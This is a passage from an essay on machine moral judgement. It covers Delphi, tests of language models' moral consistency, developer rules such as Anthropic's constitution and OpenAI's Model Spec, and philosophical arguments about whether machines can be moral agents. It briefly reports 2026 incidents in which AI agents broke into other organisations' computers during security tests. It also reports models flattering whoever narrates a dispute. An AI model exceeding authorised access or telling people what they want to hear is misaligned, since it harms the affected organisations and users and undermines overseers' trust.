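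They mainly object that an average of opinions is not a system of ethics. Ethical views change because people argue and dissent, and a model of present opinion leaves that process out. Railton similarly notes that average opinion was very different 200 or 300 years ago, and that we think it has improved in some ways. A Delphi trained then would have reproduced views that most people now reject.

Jiang and colleagues answer that Delphi only describes what a particular group of people think. Talat and colleagues reply that the output "it's wrong" is an instruction to the user about how to behave, whatever the machine's designers intended. A pollster can report that most people disapprove of something without disapproving of it herself, and Delphi's answers could have been worded that way. But Jiang and colleagues did not treat opinion as the final standard. In the human rights test, they counted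 every statement Delphi rejected as an error, whatever crowdworkers might have thought of it. They later built a hybrid that combines Delphi's verdicts with ten written moral principles, such as one against killing, and computes the most consistent overall judgement. The principles can therefore correct what Delphi learned from examples.

### Right answers and right reasons

Today's chatbots learn about morality less directly than Delphi did. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, including novels, court rulings and arguments about right and wrong. People then rate its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* links this second stage both to closer agreement with human values and to *sycophancy*, a tendency to give people the answers they want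 to hear.

The resulting verdicts are often close to ordinary human ones. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The explanations are well received too. The philosopher Joshua May tells UAB Reporter (2026) that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, even to that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. A machine that gets this result has gone a long way towards passing the comparative Moral Turing Test.

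A model that agrees more closely with people does not always make better moral judgements. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares models with people on nine preferences about whom a driverless car should save, including saving the fit over the unfit and people of high status over those of low status. A model that ignored status would agree less with people who care about it, but its judgements might be better.

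In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, May and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities therefore distinguish *moral performance*, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the danger of confusing the two a "facsimile problem", since a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that competence in this sense is weaker than full moral agency.

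Orwell's essay shows why a good answer is weak evidence of competence. If someone describes the scene at Huesca to a chatbot and it recommends sparing the man because he is holding up his trousers, it may have worked out why they matter. It may also be repeating Orwell, whose essay has been on the internet for years. May and his colleagues recommend new cases that the models cannot have seen, and variations that change one thing at a time:

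| What changes | Example | What a competent judge does |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant fact | A man lies to his wife to hide a surprise party instead of an affair. | Changes the verdict |
| An irrelevant detail | He lies on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. | Keeps the verdict |
| The form of the question | "Wrong" comes second in the list of answers instead of first. | Keeps the verdict |
| The narrator | The wife tells the story instead of the husband, with the same facts. | Blames the same person |

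A model has to pass all these tests, because one that condemned every lie would pass the last three, and one that changed its verdict at random would sometimes pass the first.

### Rewording, reordering and retelling

Language models can give inconsistent answers even when the facts stay the same. May and his colleagues report a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or answer briefly in their own words. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* notes that posing the same dilemma twice can produce different judgements with different reasons.

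*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) shows that making a language model's moral verdicts more consistent does not necessarily improve its judgement. The researchers trained a model by having it reward its own moral arguments. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of pairs of highly ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6 per cent afterwards. They also gave it personal conflicts told from each side. It sided with whoever was telling the story in 45.3 per cent of these conflicts before training and 44.0 per cent afterwards.

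They also tried putting four worked examples in the instructions, without any training. Well-chosen examples cut changes of verdict to 2.1 per cent and siding with both narrators to 26.8 per cent. Arbitrary examples cut changes of verdict almost as much, to 4.3 per cent, but left siding with both narrators at 48.8 per cent. Making a model stick to its answer is therefore easier than making it stop flattering people, and a test that only reorders the options will not detect the flattery.

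A model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same answer when the facts have changed. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* describes a test in which researchers changed a few words of a scenario so that its meaning changed substantially. An example would be changing "she returned the lost wallet" to "she retained the lost wallet". They predicted that people's ratings would move more than the models', because a model may respond to how similar the two sentences look. If so, the correlation of 0.95 arose partly because some scenarios were worded like sentences the models had already learned to associate with approval or disapproval.

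*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reviews evidence that people's moral judgements also shift with irrelevant influences such as the order and wording of questions, and adds that nobody has settled whether the effects are larger in language models. Its own experiment asks models which of two situations is morally worse, presenting each pair in both orders. The answers can show whether a model that judges cruelty worse than dishonesty, and dishonesty worse than disloyalty, also judges cruelty worse than disloyalty. A few inconsistencies would not show that a model has no moral competence, unless we would conclude the same about people.

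### Noticing what matters

Many moral tests make the task easier by mentioning little besides the morally important facts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations concentrate on whether models match human judgements of carefully prepared cases.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and co-workers, 2025) tested AI models on five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, saying what reasons they give, reaching a coherent judgement and recognising when information is missing. In the second experiment, which buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at finding them. This reversed the more favourable result from ready-made scenarios and supports the older worry about relevance, at least for the models of early 2025.

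Two studies from 2026 reach more optimistic conclusions. One, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, adds distractions such as irrelevant details and earlier chat messages to the MORPH-1K set of cases. A program then measures how similar in meaning a model's lists of relevant features are with and without the distractions. The researchers conclude that models are more sensitive to moral features than previous work suggested. But their measure rewards consistency, so a model that overlooked the same important fact both times could still score well.

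*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) responds to tests on which even the best models did surprisingly badly. These tests mark a model's answer against a list of moral considerations that people have drawn up. When the researchers had leading models draw up such lists themselves, the models' lists captured 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations on the human ones and contained at least 2.26 times as many distinct relevant considerations. A model can therefore lose marks for leaving out a consideration it would have listed if asked. This is good evidence that models can recognise moral considerations, but deciding how much each one should count is a separate skill, and a longer list makes it harder.

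The explanations models give also may not reliably predict what they will choose. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models using Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Most adults justify their choices at stage 4, by appeal to law and social order. The models nearly always gave justifications from stages 5 and 6, which appeal to a social contract or universal principles, but some made choices typical of a lower stage. The models also reasoned in much the same style about every dilemma, whereas people vary. They may have learned to give answers that sound principled without using the principles to decide.

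For all these tests, somebody has to sort relevant details from irrelevant ones. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes the instructions for making trivial changes to a dilemma, such as swapping sunny weather for rain or altering a colour or a minor hobby. Those changes are safe in most stories, but a test writer editing the story of Huesca might easily have given the running man a belt, assuming that his clothes didn't matter. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) covers harder cases, such as how close the people involved are to each other. Closeness sways human judges, and philosophers disagree about whether it should. A test can show that a model responds to what the test writer considers relevant, so the test's value depends on the writer's moral judgement.

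May doubts that any current system has moral competence but thinks future ones might. The evidence supports a slightly different description, that current models have parts of moral competence to uneven degrees. They are good at listing considerations when asked, less reliable at ignoring who is asking, and largely untested on whether the considerations they list determine their answers.

### Rules and judgement in today's chatbots

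Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, explains why the company generally prefers cultivating good judgement to relying on rules. Rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, but they cannot anticipate every situation. Anthropic also worries that a model may generalise badly from a narrow rule. If training made Claude recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this did not help the person, Claude might come to put protecting itself above meeting people's needs in other situations too.

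The constitution still contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to put not undermining human oversight above its own ethical judgement, because training may have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing. Claude may refuse to take part in something it judges wrong, but it may not deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it. Anthropic is thus trying to teach Claude moral discretion while limiting how far Claude may act on it.

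OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on authority. It ranks OpenAI's basic rules above the instructions of companies that build products on its models, and those companies' instructions above the user's. Much of it still calls for judgement, since the model has to work out what people intend as well as what they literally ask for. In the editions from late 2025, the model should default to doing nothing if two of the basic rules conflict. Arkin's governor has a similar default, but OpenAI's rules influence a model mostly through training, so nothing guarantees that the model will follow them.

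### Good answers and good conduct

In nearly all the experiments above, researchers ask a model what someone should do. In 2026 developers disclosed several incidents in which AI agents (language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) went beyond what people had authorised. Some agents broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. If asked whether an agent may do that, a chatbot would very probably say no.

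A model could give the right answer and still do the wrong thing in at least two ways. An agent working on a technical task may fail to identify a moral problem because nobody has presented the task as a dilemma. Or it may identify the problem and carry on because training has rewarded it for finishing tasks. People can fail in both ways too, so the incidents do not prove that the models have no moral judgement. But they show that developers cannot infer how an agent will behave from its answers to questions about behaviour, so they have to watch what it does when it has tools, a goal and an opportunity to overstep.

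### The claim that machines cannot handle context

Current language models routinely adjust their judgements to context, which critics used to argue machines could not do. That claim was still plausible for general-purpose models in 2021. GPT-3 disapproved of mowing the lawn at night even if the person lived in the middle of nowhere, and Delphi got this right only after training on moral examples. Dreyfus was right that nobody could list all the tacit knowledge behind human decisions, but a network can learn a good deal of it from text without a list.

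A narrower version of the claim survives. Someone who types a dilemma into a chatbot has usually already picked out the facts that matter. If the description of Huesca mentions the man's trousers, the model can work out why they might be a reason not to shoot. A robot in the ditch would get camera images that show the trousers along with the mud, the sandbags and the colour of the man's hair. Kilov and colleagues found that several models had trouble picking out what mattered even in written stories with added detail. The later, more optimistic studies also used text, so they don't show how well a robot would do with what it sees.

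## Whether a moral agent must understand its reasons and own its decisions

Suppose engineers solve this problem, and a robot in Orwell's ditch picks out the man's trousers from the mud and the sandbags, gives them the weight a good person would, and lowers its rifle. Some philosophers would still deny that it had made a moral judgement, because they think a robot could do everything a moral agent should do without being one. They variously say that a moral agent must be conscious, must act for the right reasons, or must make decisions that are its own in a way no machine's can be.

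### Moral zombies

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of experience, such as how pain feels. A mental state is access conscious when memory and reasoning can use its contents. A driverless car that detects a cyclist, predicts her path and brakes uses information in roughly this way, but it may feel nothing. Semler thinks a moral agent plainly needs access consciousness, so the dispute is about whether it also needs phenomenal consciousness.

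Kenneth Himma thinks it must. St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018), in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, quote his summary of the standard account, which comes down to free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. Himma admits that nobody understands free choice well. His argument from knowledge of right and wrong runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must know the difference between right and wrong.
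2. To know the difference, it must understand moral concepts as well as use moral words correctly.
3. Only a conscious being can understand anything.
4. So a machine without consciousness cannot be a moral agent.

Himma supports the third line with Searle's Chinese room. The example suggests that understanding takes more than running a program, but it doesn't show that experience is what's missing, because the person in the room is conscious and still doesn't understand Chinese.

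Carissa Véliz calls algorithms moral zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human being but has no experiences. Véliz argues that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing what pain feels like. In her view, an algorithm that feels nothing can store a list of values with a number for each, but it doesn't value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons. In a passage that Semler quotes, she says it is enough for a moral agent "to have a sense of what pleasure and pain are"; it need not have felt every kind of pain.

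Arkin's governor fits this description well. It classes the possible deaths in the taxi under a table column for low damage. If a programmer mistakenly swapped that column with the one for high damage, the governor would permit high damage and forbid low damage, and it would have no basis for detecting the error.

In their 2004 account of "mind-less morality", Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders define moral agency without mentioning conscious experience. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or harm and it meets three criteria. It must be *interactive*, meaning that it and its surroundings affect each other; *autonomous*, meaning that it can change its own state without an outside prompt; and *adaptable*, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which it operates.

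An email filter could qualify as a moral agent. It reacts to incoming messages, deletes old ones overnight, and revises its criteria whenever the user moves a message out of the junk folder. It can do harm by hiding a hospital's message. But whether it counts as adaptable depends on the level of description. A user who sees only which messages disappear sees a filter that changes its rules, while a programmer reading the code sees one learning procedure that never changes.

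It may seem odd that moral agency should depend on the observer. A defender can answer that we also lose sight of people if we describe them as molecules, and that we should choose the description that suits our purpose. A more serious problem is that the criteria are so easy to meet that a rescue dog that finds a lost child counts as a moral agent, though nobody thinks it knows right from wrong. Semler calls such accounts "highly revisionary". Himma and Véliz could accept everything Floridi and Sanders say about the email filter and still deny that the filter knows it has done anything wrong. To answer them, someone has to show that a machine without experience could meet their more demanding standard.

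### A robot with everything except experience

Semler tries to show this by imagining philosophers who help engineers build a robot that can have any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. She asks whether the robot could still have the capacities that stricter accounts of moral agency require.

| Capacity | Why it may seem to require experience | Semler's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional action | Acting involves wanting something, and wanting is a feeling. | Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling anything about it. |
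| Moral concepts | Nobody knows what pain is without having felt it. | An agent can know that people try to avoid pain, how it affects them and that causing it is bad. That is enough to know its obligations. |
| Responsiveness to moral reasons | People feel moral reasons pulling at them. | People also make moral decisions from a distance, or against what they feel. |
| Moral understanding | A being that has never suffered cannot see what is wrong with causing suffering. | People understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what the octopus feels. |

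Semler's answer about concepts is persuasive. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares the concept of moral wrongness with the concept of red. Rodogno argues that a blind woman with a device that identifies colours by touch would not have the concept of red, because she could not grasp why some colours excite people and others calm them. Semler replies that she could learn these connections and even work some out, for example by associating red with fire and blood. Denying that she has any concept of red sets the standard too high.

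The octopus example is less persuasive, because the people who sympathise with it have felt pain themselves. Véliz could say that they extrapolate from their own experience, and that a robot would have none to extrapolate from. Semler answers that such extrapolation is unreliable. Having been sad does not give someone an understanding of depression, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that it did. But even if ordinary sadness is a poor guide to depression, a person who had never been sad might understand it even less.

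A being without experience would presumably have to learn from others that pain is bad. We can likewise learn from critics that a painting we haven't seen is beautiful. That is enough to decide whether to insure it, but we would hesitate to say that we appreciated it. Semler's robot may know in a similar way that cruelty is wrong, and it could use this knowledge to avoid being cruel. Whether it also understands the wrongness depends on whether moral understanding is more like knowing from critics that a painting is beautiful or more like appreciating it. Semler admits that her view is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She concludes that the burden of proof is on those who say that experience is necessary.

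Psychopaths are the nearest thing to a test case for whether a moral agent must be able to feel with others. They are commonly described as good at working out what others feel but not sharing the feeling. If they are not moral agents, this suggests that moral agency requires that ability. Semler suggests that psychopaths may instead be moral agents who behave badly, or that their agency may be impaired because they are poor at governing themselves rationally. Neither explanation would rule out moral agency in a robot that reasoned well but felt nothing.

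St Amant and colleagues make a related objection about caring. They imagine a man called John who acts freely and knows right from wrong but cannot care about anything. They think we would worry about John even if he had always been a model citizen, and that it would matter to us whether he really cared or only pretended to. For the same reason, they doubt that programming a robot to simulate empathy would make it a moral agent.

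Semler replies that an agent without consciousness can still desire that others be well off, if a desire is a state that drives action rather than a feeling. This answers one part of the worry about John, that nothing keeps him behaving well. If all of a robot's decisions depended on other people's welfare, that dependence would keep it behaving well. The reply would not satisfy a person who wanted the robot to feel concern about what happened to her.

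### Other minds

Himma and Véliz both assume that machines are not conscious. Defenders of machines can answer that nobody observes another person's experiences. We infer that other people are in pain from their wincing and complaining, so if a robot winced and complained in all the same circumstances, it would be inconsistent to deny that it was in pain. Turing made a similar reply in 1950 to the objection that a machine could not really feel.

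In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that this misdescribes how people know each other. He follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that we don't normally infer that a friend is sad from the evidence of her face. We see the sadness in her face, and we doubt it only in special circumstances, such as when she is acting in a play. With a machine, we can always doubt whether its output matches anything inside it, and more output will not remove the doubt.

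This describes well how people treat one another, but it doesn't prove that the attitude is reliable. People have often failed to see suffering in the faces of animals, or of people they despised. A better reason for treating a person and a chatbot differently is that the evidence differs. Someone who cries out when she burns her hand has a body and a nervous system like mine. A chatbot that writes movingly about burns learned to do so from text by people who had felt them, so it might write much the same whether or not it felt anything.

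The other-minds reply is therefore weak when the evidence is a language model's words. It would be much stronger for a robot with a detailed copy of a human brain. Even at its strongest, the reply shows only that a machine might be conscious. It does not establish Semler's claim that a moral agent can do without consciousness.

### The sociopath and the racist

An agent can be fully conscious and still act for bad reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, follow their argument about codifiability with another that doesn't depend on it. This time they suppose that autonomous weapons could make moral decisions as good as a human soldier's, and object to the weapons anyway:

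1. Those who decide matters of life and death should act for the right reasons, even when what they do is permissible.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must either have a suitable belief and desire or take some fact to count in favour of the act.
3. A machine has no beliefs or desires and cannot take anything to count in favour of an act.
4. So an autonomous weapon cannot kill for the right reasons.
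5. So there is a moral objection to deploying it, however good its decisions are.

They support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers whose country is defending itself against an invasion. The racist soldier hates the ethnic group most of the invaders belong to, and joins the army to kill them. The sociopathic soldier hates nobody, but he never sees the fact that an action would hurt someone as a reason against it. Both men follow the laws of war exactly and kill only people they are permitted to kill. Purves and colleagues expect us to find something wrong with sending either man to fight.

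The intuition has support elsewhere in ethics. Writers on just war since Augustine have held that soldiers should fight with the right intention. We also judge a police officer partly by her motives, even when she is only doing her job. Purves and colleagues accept the possible objection that every army contains some sociopaths, but they distinguish between failing to screen out a few of them and deliberately sending large numbers to war. They think deploying autonomous weapons would be more like the deliberate policy.

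Some of our unease may come from facts that the examples are supposed to exclude. Although the racist soldier is supposed to obey the laws of war, we still wonder what he will do when nobody is watching, or after the war. A machine that had passed enough tests would not raise quite the same worry. The racist also wrongs the people he kills by hating them, which a machine does not do. The sociopath is more like the machine, and his case is less disturbing.

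*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) bases a reply on this difference. Real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, but some act out of hatred or revenge. The article argues that it is morally better to deploy weapons that can never act for the wrong reason, and that only an idealised picture of soldiers would justify preferring them for their reasons. This depends on how bad the wrong reasons are. If nine soldiers in ten fire for the right reasons and one fires out of hatred, someone who thinks the nine make up for the one can still prefer soldiers without assuming that they all act for the right reasons.

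Orwell held his fire only "partly" because of the trousers, so he too would fail if moral agency required purely moral reasons. A sensible version of the first premise requires only that the right reasons play some part in the decision, but a robot that could not act for any reason would still fail.

### What the objection can and cannot do

Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, presents Purves and colleagues as concluding that deploying autonomous weapons is impermissible, and argues that their reasoning is unsound. However, Purves and colleagues hold only that there is always a strong moral reason against letting a machine make life-or-death decisions, and that other reasons can outweigh it, for example if the machine made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

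Purves and colleagues compare an ordinary landmine, which kills whoever steps on it, including children, with a hypothetical one that could recognise combatants and explode only under them. They concede that their objection applies only to the hypothetical landmine, because only that one would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without the right reasons. They also accept that it would be better in an important respect, because it would spare civilians.

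The landmine example exposes a difficulty in their position. An ordinary landmine needs no reasons because it makes no choices, so we look at the reasons of the people who laid it. If the improved landmine is also only a device, we should look at its owners' reasons too, and those may be good. The objection works only if the improved landmine is enough of an agent to choose its victims but not enough of one to have reasons for choosing them. The sociopathic soldier is such an agent because he has a mind and makes choices with it, but it is less clear that a sensor with a program attached is one.

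### Taking something as a reason

The third premise, that a machine cannot take anything as a reason, depends on what taking something as a reason involves. Purves and colleagues mention two accounts. T. M. Scanlon thinks it is roughly having a belief-like attitude that one thing counts in favour of another. Mark Schroeder thinks the fact must be salient, so that you find yourself thinking of it whenever you consider the act. Purves and colleagues deny that artificial intelligence can have either attitude. They explicitly disagree with Sparrow, who had earlier been willing to grant future machines "beliefs" and "desires", at least in inverted commas.

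A functionalist would explain both attitudes by what they do. On this view, a belief-like attitude that pain counts against an act is a state that makes the agent less likely to perform acts that would cause pain, and a fact is salient if it keeps affecting the agent's deliberation. Machines might have such states, so the third premise depends on rejecting functionalism, at least for attitudes towards reasons.

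The functionalist has to avoid counting every response to a feature as a response to a reason. A coin-sorting machine responds to weight, but it doesn't treat a coin's weight as a reason for anything. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* points out that a useful military robot would have to tell combatants from non-combatants, as human soldiers do. A robot could do this the way the machine sorts coins, by putting the two groups on separate lists.

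Semler asks for more than correct sorting. In her example, Aleks can walk home by a short path on which he would injure a bystander, or by a longer path on which he would hurt nobody. To respond to the moral reasons, he has to do three things:

1. He notices that somebody would get hurt and that this matters morally.
2. He treats it as counting against the short path.
3. He lets it affect his choice, so that he would have chosen differently if the facts had been different.

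A robot could do all of this without feeling anything. Semler says that if a robot believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right and therefore helps, it acts for a moral reason. Purves and colleagues would call the robot's beliefs and desires imitations. They would then have to explain what a real belief does that the robot's does not, or say that the two differ in something other than what they do.

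Semler also thinks that a moral agent must understand its reasons, since someone could recognise reasons and weigh them correctly by following a rulebook. She takes her account of the abilities involved from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in their own words, conclude that the act is wrong from the facts, and identify the facts that make it wrong when told that it is. They can also make both inferences in similar but different cases. Arkin's governor has hardly any of these abilities. It can report which rule blocked an attack, but it cannot apply the point of its rule about cemeteries to a funeral in an open field.

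### Do language models act for reasons?

The weapons Purves and colleagues had in mind in 2015 could not hold a conversation or diagnose an illness from a list of symptoms, so it was easy to believe that such machines never took anything as a reason. A language model can do both, and it can give reasons for its answers. Their objection is meant to apply to more capable machines too, but the machines' limited abilities can no longer be used to support it.

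Semler's paper concerns machines in general, and she does not claim that any existing machine is a moral agent. She excludes cash machines and simple chatbots. She accepts that some current systems use moral concepts accurately, but thinks having a concept probably takes more. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. That person should also be able to tell a moral rule, such as a ban on hitting people, from a convention, such as a dress code.

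Today's language models do well by several of these standards, at least in writing. They can recombine concepts freely, explain why an act is wrong and apply the explanation to a new case. It is harder to show that the reasons they give are the ones that produce their answers. A man who refuses to lend money to his brother may say that debt spoils families when he is actually just stingy. His explanation shows that he knows a good reason, but we can learn whether he acts on it only by seeing if he still refuses when lending would cost him nothing.

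May and his colleagues use "moral competence" to mean giving an answer because of the considerations that make it appropriate. This is close to what Purves and colleagues mean by acting for the right reasons. Tests that change one fact at a time can therefore also test the premise that machines cannot respond to reasons. A model that sides with whoever is telling the story is responding to the narrator rather than the merits of the case. Such failures count against that model, but they are a matter of degree.

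We could say that a model acts for moral reasons in Semler's sense only if we found something in it that works like a desire to do right and guides its conduct across many different tasks. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 kept working towards a goal despite obstacles. On a functional account, it is easier to credit them with a desire to finish the task than with a desire to do right.

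On a functionalist view, then, whether a language model is a moral agent is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one model to the next. Véliz would say that no experiment of this kind could settle the question, because a moral zombie would pass them all.

### The son and the app

Robert Sparrow's objection would apply even if a machine always gave the right answer. He takes it from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, who holds that a moral problem belongs to the particular person who faces it. Sparrow explains the idea with three stories.

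Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who taught that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he often put his own family first. Adam loves him and doesn't know what to do. He downloads an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that very accurately predicts what a panel of experts would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

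Brian wants to know what a mortgage would cost him but struggles with compound interest, so he uses an app to do the calculation. Charles's car is making a strange noise. He takes it to a garage that a friend recommends and accepts the engineer's advice without further thought.

Brian and Charles behave sensibly, but Adam, in Sparrow's view, is a caricature of somebody thinking about a moral question. If the mortgage app makes a mistake, Brian can tell himself that he relied on a good source. But if Adam comes to believe that his father should have lived, having followed the best advice available will not comfort him, and any remorse he feels will be about what he himself did.

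Sparrow does not conclude that morality is a matter of opinion, because Adam could not be torn between two choices if neither could be wrong. He also accepts that Adam could seek advice. Adam could ask the doctors how well his father would recover, or learn from an ethicist how to compare expected benefits. He might gain most from talking to someone who had once faced the same choice. But Sparrow thinks Adam must make the decision himself, while anybody with the right skills could do Brian's calculation for him.

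This story is hard to use against machines. If Adam had no app but did whatever a wise old friend said without thinking about it, he would be just as shallow, yet this would not show that his friend was incapable of moral judgement. The story bears on how Adam should make his decision, but it gives no reason to think that the app's verdict is any worse than the friend's.

### Moral authority

Sparrow replies that the friend could have *moral authority*, which no machine can have. We listen to some people on grief or courage because of how they have lived and how seriously they speak. We learn nothing from the same words when others say them, and the words can be banal when printed on a tea towel. If moral truths were like scientific ones, a teacher could cover ethics in a short handout telling students to be honest and not to harm people unnecessarily. Sparrow thinks a machine cannot stand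 behind its words, because it has no life that could show it understood them and no face or voice that could show us it meant them, so at best it can advise us as a book does.

Orwell's essay gives this some support. Part of its force comes from his having been in the ditch with a rifle and not firing. If a language model had produced the same essay, the sentence about not feeling like shooting would be false, because nobody would have been there to feel it. But some moral insights don't depend on a witness once somebody has put them into words. A reader can consider whether a man holding up his trousers is "visibly a fellow-creature" without knowing anything about the author.

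Sparrow also claims that nobody can calculate how reliable a moral adviser is, as one can with an accountant. This is hard to reconcile with his use of slavery as proof that most people can be wrong about ethics. If so, someone who defended slavery has a worse record than someone who opposed it, and we can say so without looking at their faces. Comparing advisers' records would be harder on questions like Adam's, where people still disagree.

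### Decisions that are the machine's own

A robot at Huesca would be making a decision, not giving advice, so Sparrow needs a further argument to exclude it:

1. A moral decision must be a decision *for* the one who makes it.
2. It can be a decision for someone only if it makes sense to suppose that he might feel remorse about it.
3. It makes no sense to suppose this about a machine.
4. So a machine cannot make a moral decision.

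The second premise concerns whether it makes sense to attribute remorse to someone, whether or not they feel it. A cheerful murderer may never feel remorse, but we can understand what it would be for him to feel it. Sparrow says that for a machine's remorse to make sense, we would have to be able to imagine guilt blighting its life or forgiveness transforming it. We would also have to be able to tell its real remorse from pretence, which he thinks requires a body and face about as expressive as our own. Arkin's guilt variable can disable a helicopter's bombs, but it would be strange to pity the helicopter for what it had become.

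Sparrow's emphasis on faces is open to question. A person whose face is completely paralysed can feel remorse, and we can believe this without seeing it. He could reply that we understand her remorse because she belongs to a kind of creature that normally shows it. That reply wouldn't rule out remorse in a machine that lived among people for years and behaved consistently with the regrets it expressed. Sparrow allows that we might be justified in attributing remorse to such a machine, though he suspects it would then be unclear whether it was a machine at all. Given this concession, we can conclude little from his argument about what engineers could eventually build, though he struggles to imagine them succeeding.

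A more practical obstacle to owning a decision is that it can be hard to say which machine made it. St Amant and colleagues imagine confronting a robot about something bad that it has done. The robot might truthfully answer that it is an exact copy of the culprit, that its software is now a newer version, or that it is one of many robots controlled by programs on distant servers. Each answer makes it harder to find anyone whose decision it was. By contrast, a man who remembers with shame something he did twenty years ago takes it to be his own act, however much he has changed since.

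They compare the copies to drivers who roll through a stop sign. One driver hits a child who runs into the road, while her neighbours drive just as carelessly but hit nobody. She blames herself for the injury, and it would be unreasonable to blame the neighbours for it. But if one robot injures a child, engineers will correct the program in every copy, including those that have injured nobody. That is good engineering, but it treats the robots as examples of a product rather than as individuals with their own pasts.

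These facts depend on how robots are built, and engineers could build a robot with one body, one continuous memory and no copies. It would probably be more expensive to maintain and harder to correct, so manufacturers have little reason to make one. In their report, St Amant and colleagues limit their conclusion to present and near-future robots.

Some people who design ethical machines prefer that their machines not be full moral agents. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson say that their machines can make ethical decisions and act on them, but lack the qualities that allow us to hold people responsible. They consider this an advantage because they don't want machines that can act unethically. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor, expects machines with human-level intelligence to be persons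 who need to reason about morality for themselves. He would still deny them the freedom people have to set morality aside for selfish reasons.

A machine without selfish motives could still do something terrible because its sensors gave it false information or it weighed the considerations badly. The Andersons would blame its designers and builders for its unethical behaviour. Sparrow, who thinks trying to build moral machines is a mistake, likewise holds that the moral decisions about such machines remain with their designers and users.

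## What a thicker model of human agency would require

Véliz thinks machines lack a sense of what pain is, Purves thinks they do not act for the right reasons, and Sparrow thinks they lack a life that remorse could blight. A thick model of agency turns these kinds of objections into an account of what a moral agent has. Philosophers have proposed at least seven components, though few would accept all of them. A moral agent perceives what matters, cares about it, has a body that can be harmed, and has a past and commitments of its own. It also judges its own desires, owes other people reasons, and can refuse to do what they tell it.

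A functionalist will ask whether we can specify each component by what it does, which is easier than writing a rule for it. A publisher, for example, can say what a good translation has to achieve without being able to tell the translator how to produce one. Similarly, we might be able to specify what moral judgement does even if nobody can codify it.

### Noticing, caring and having a body

Practical wisdom starts with noticing which facts bear on what to do. Orwell saw that the soldier's trousers mattered, although nobody had told him to look out for such things. Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people can be good at geometry but not practically wise, because wisdom takes long experience of particular cases. The function of noticing relevant facts is easy to describe, and the description doesn't depend on what the agent is made of.

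The sociopathic soldier could also have noticed the trousers, and thought only that the man had no hand free for a weapon. Orwell treated the same fact as a reason to hold his fire because he had some concern for the man. Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, describes a similar decision by an American patrol in Afghanistan that was approaching a house that had sheltered Taliban fighters. The soldiers expected an ambush. The family sent out a young child to look after the animals and see where the soldiers were. The soldiers could have treated her as a combatant, since she was gathering information for the enemy, but they did not shoot. Zárdai doubts that they were applying an absolute ban on killing children, because on his reading the rules of war allow it in such cases. He thinks they probably acted from compassion. This case is weaker evidence than Orwell's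 because the soldiers might also have feared how the villagers would react, whereas Orwell tells us his reason.

Concern for someone consists largely in its effects. It keeps our attention on that person, changes our other plans and makes us regret failing them. A man who visits his sick sister only because a rule requires it, to use Zárdai's example, does the right thing without much concern. He will probably also behave differently from a loving brother. For instance, he may not notice that she is thirsty. A machine could do what the loving brother does, but if concern must also be felt, a functional description may leave out the feeling.

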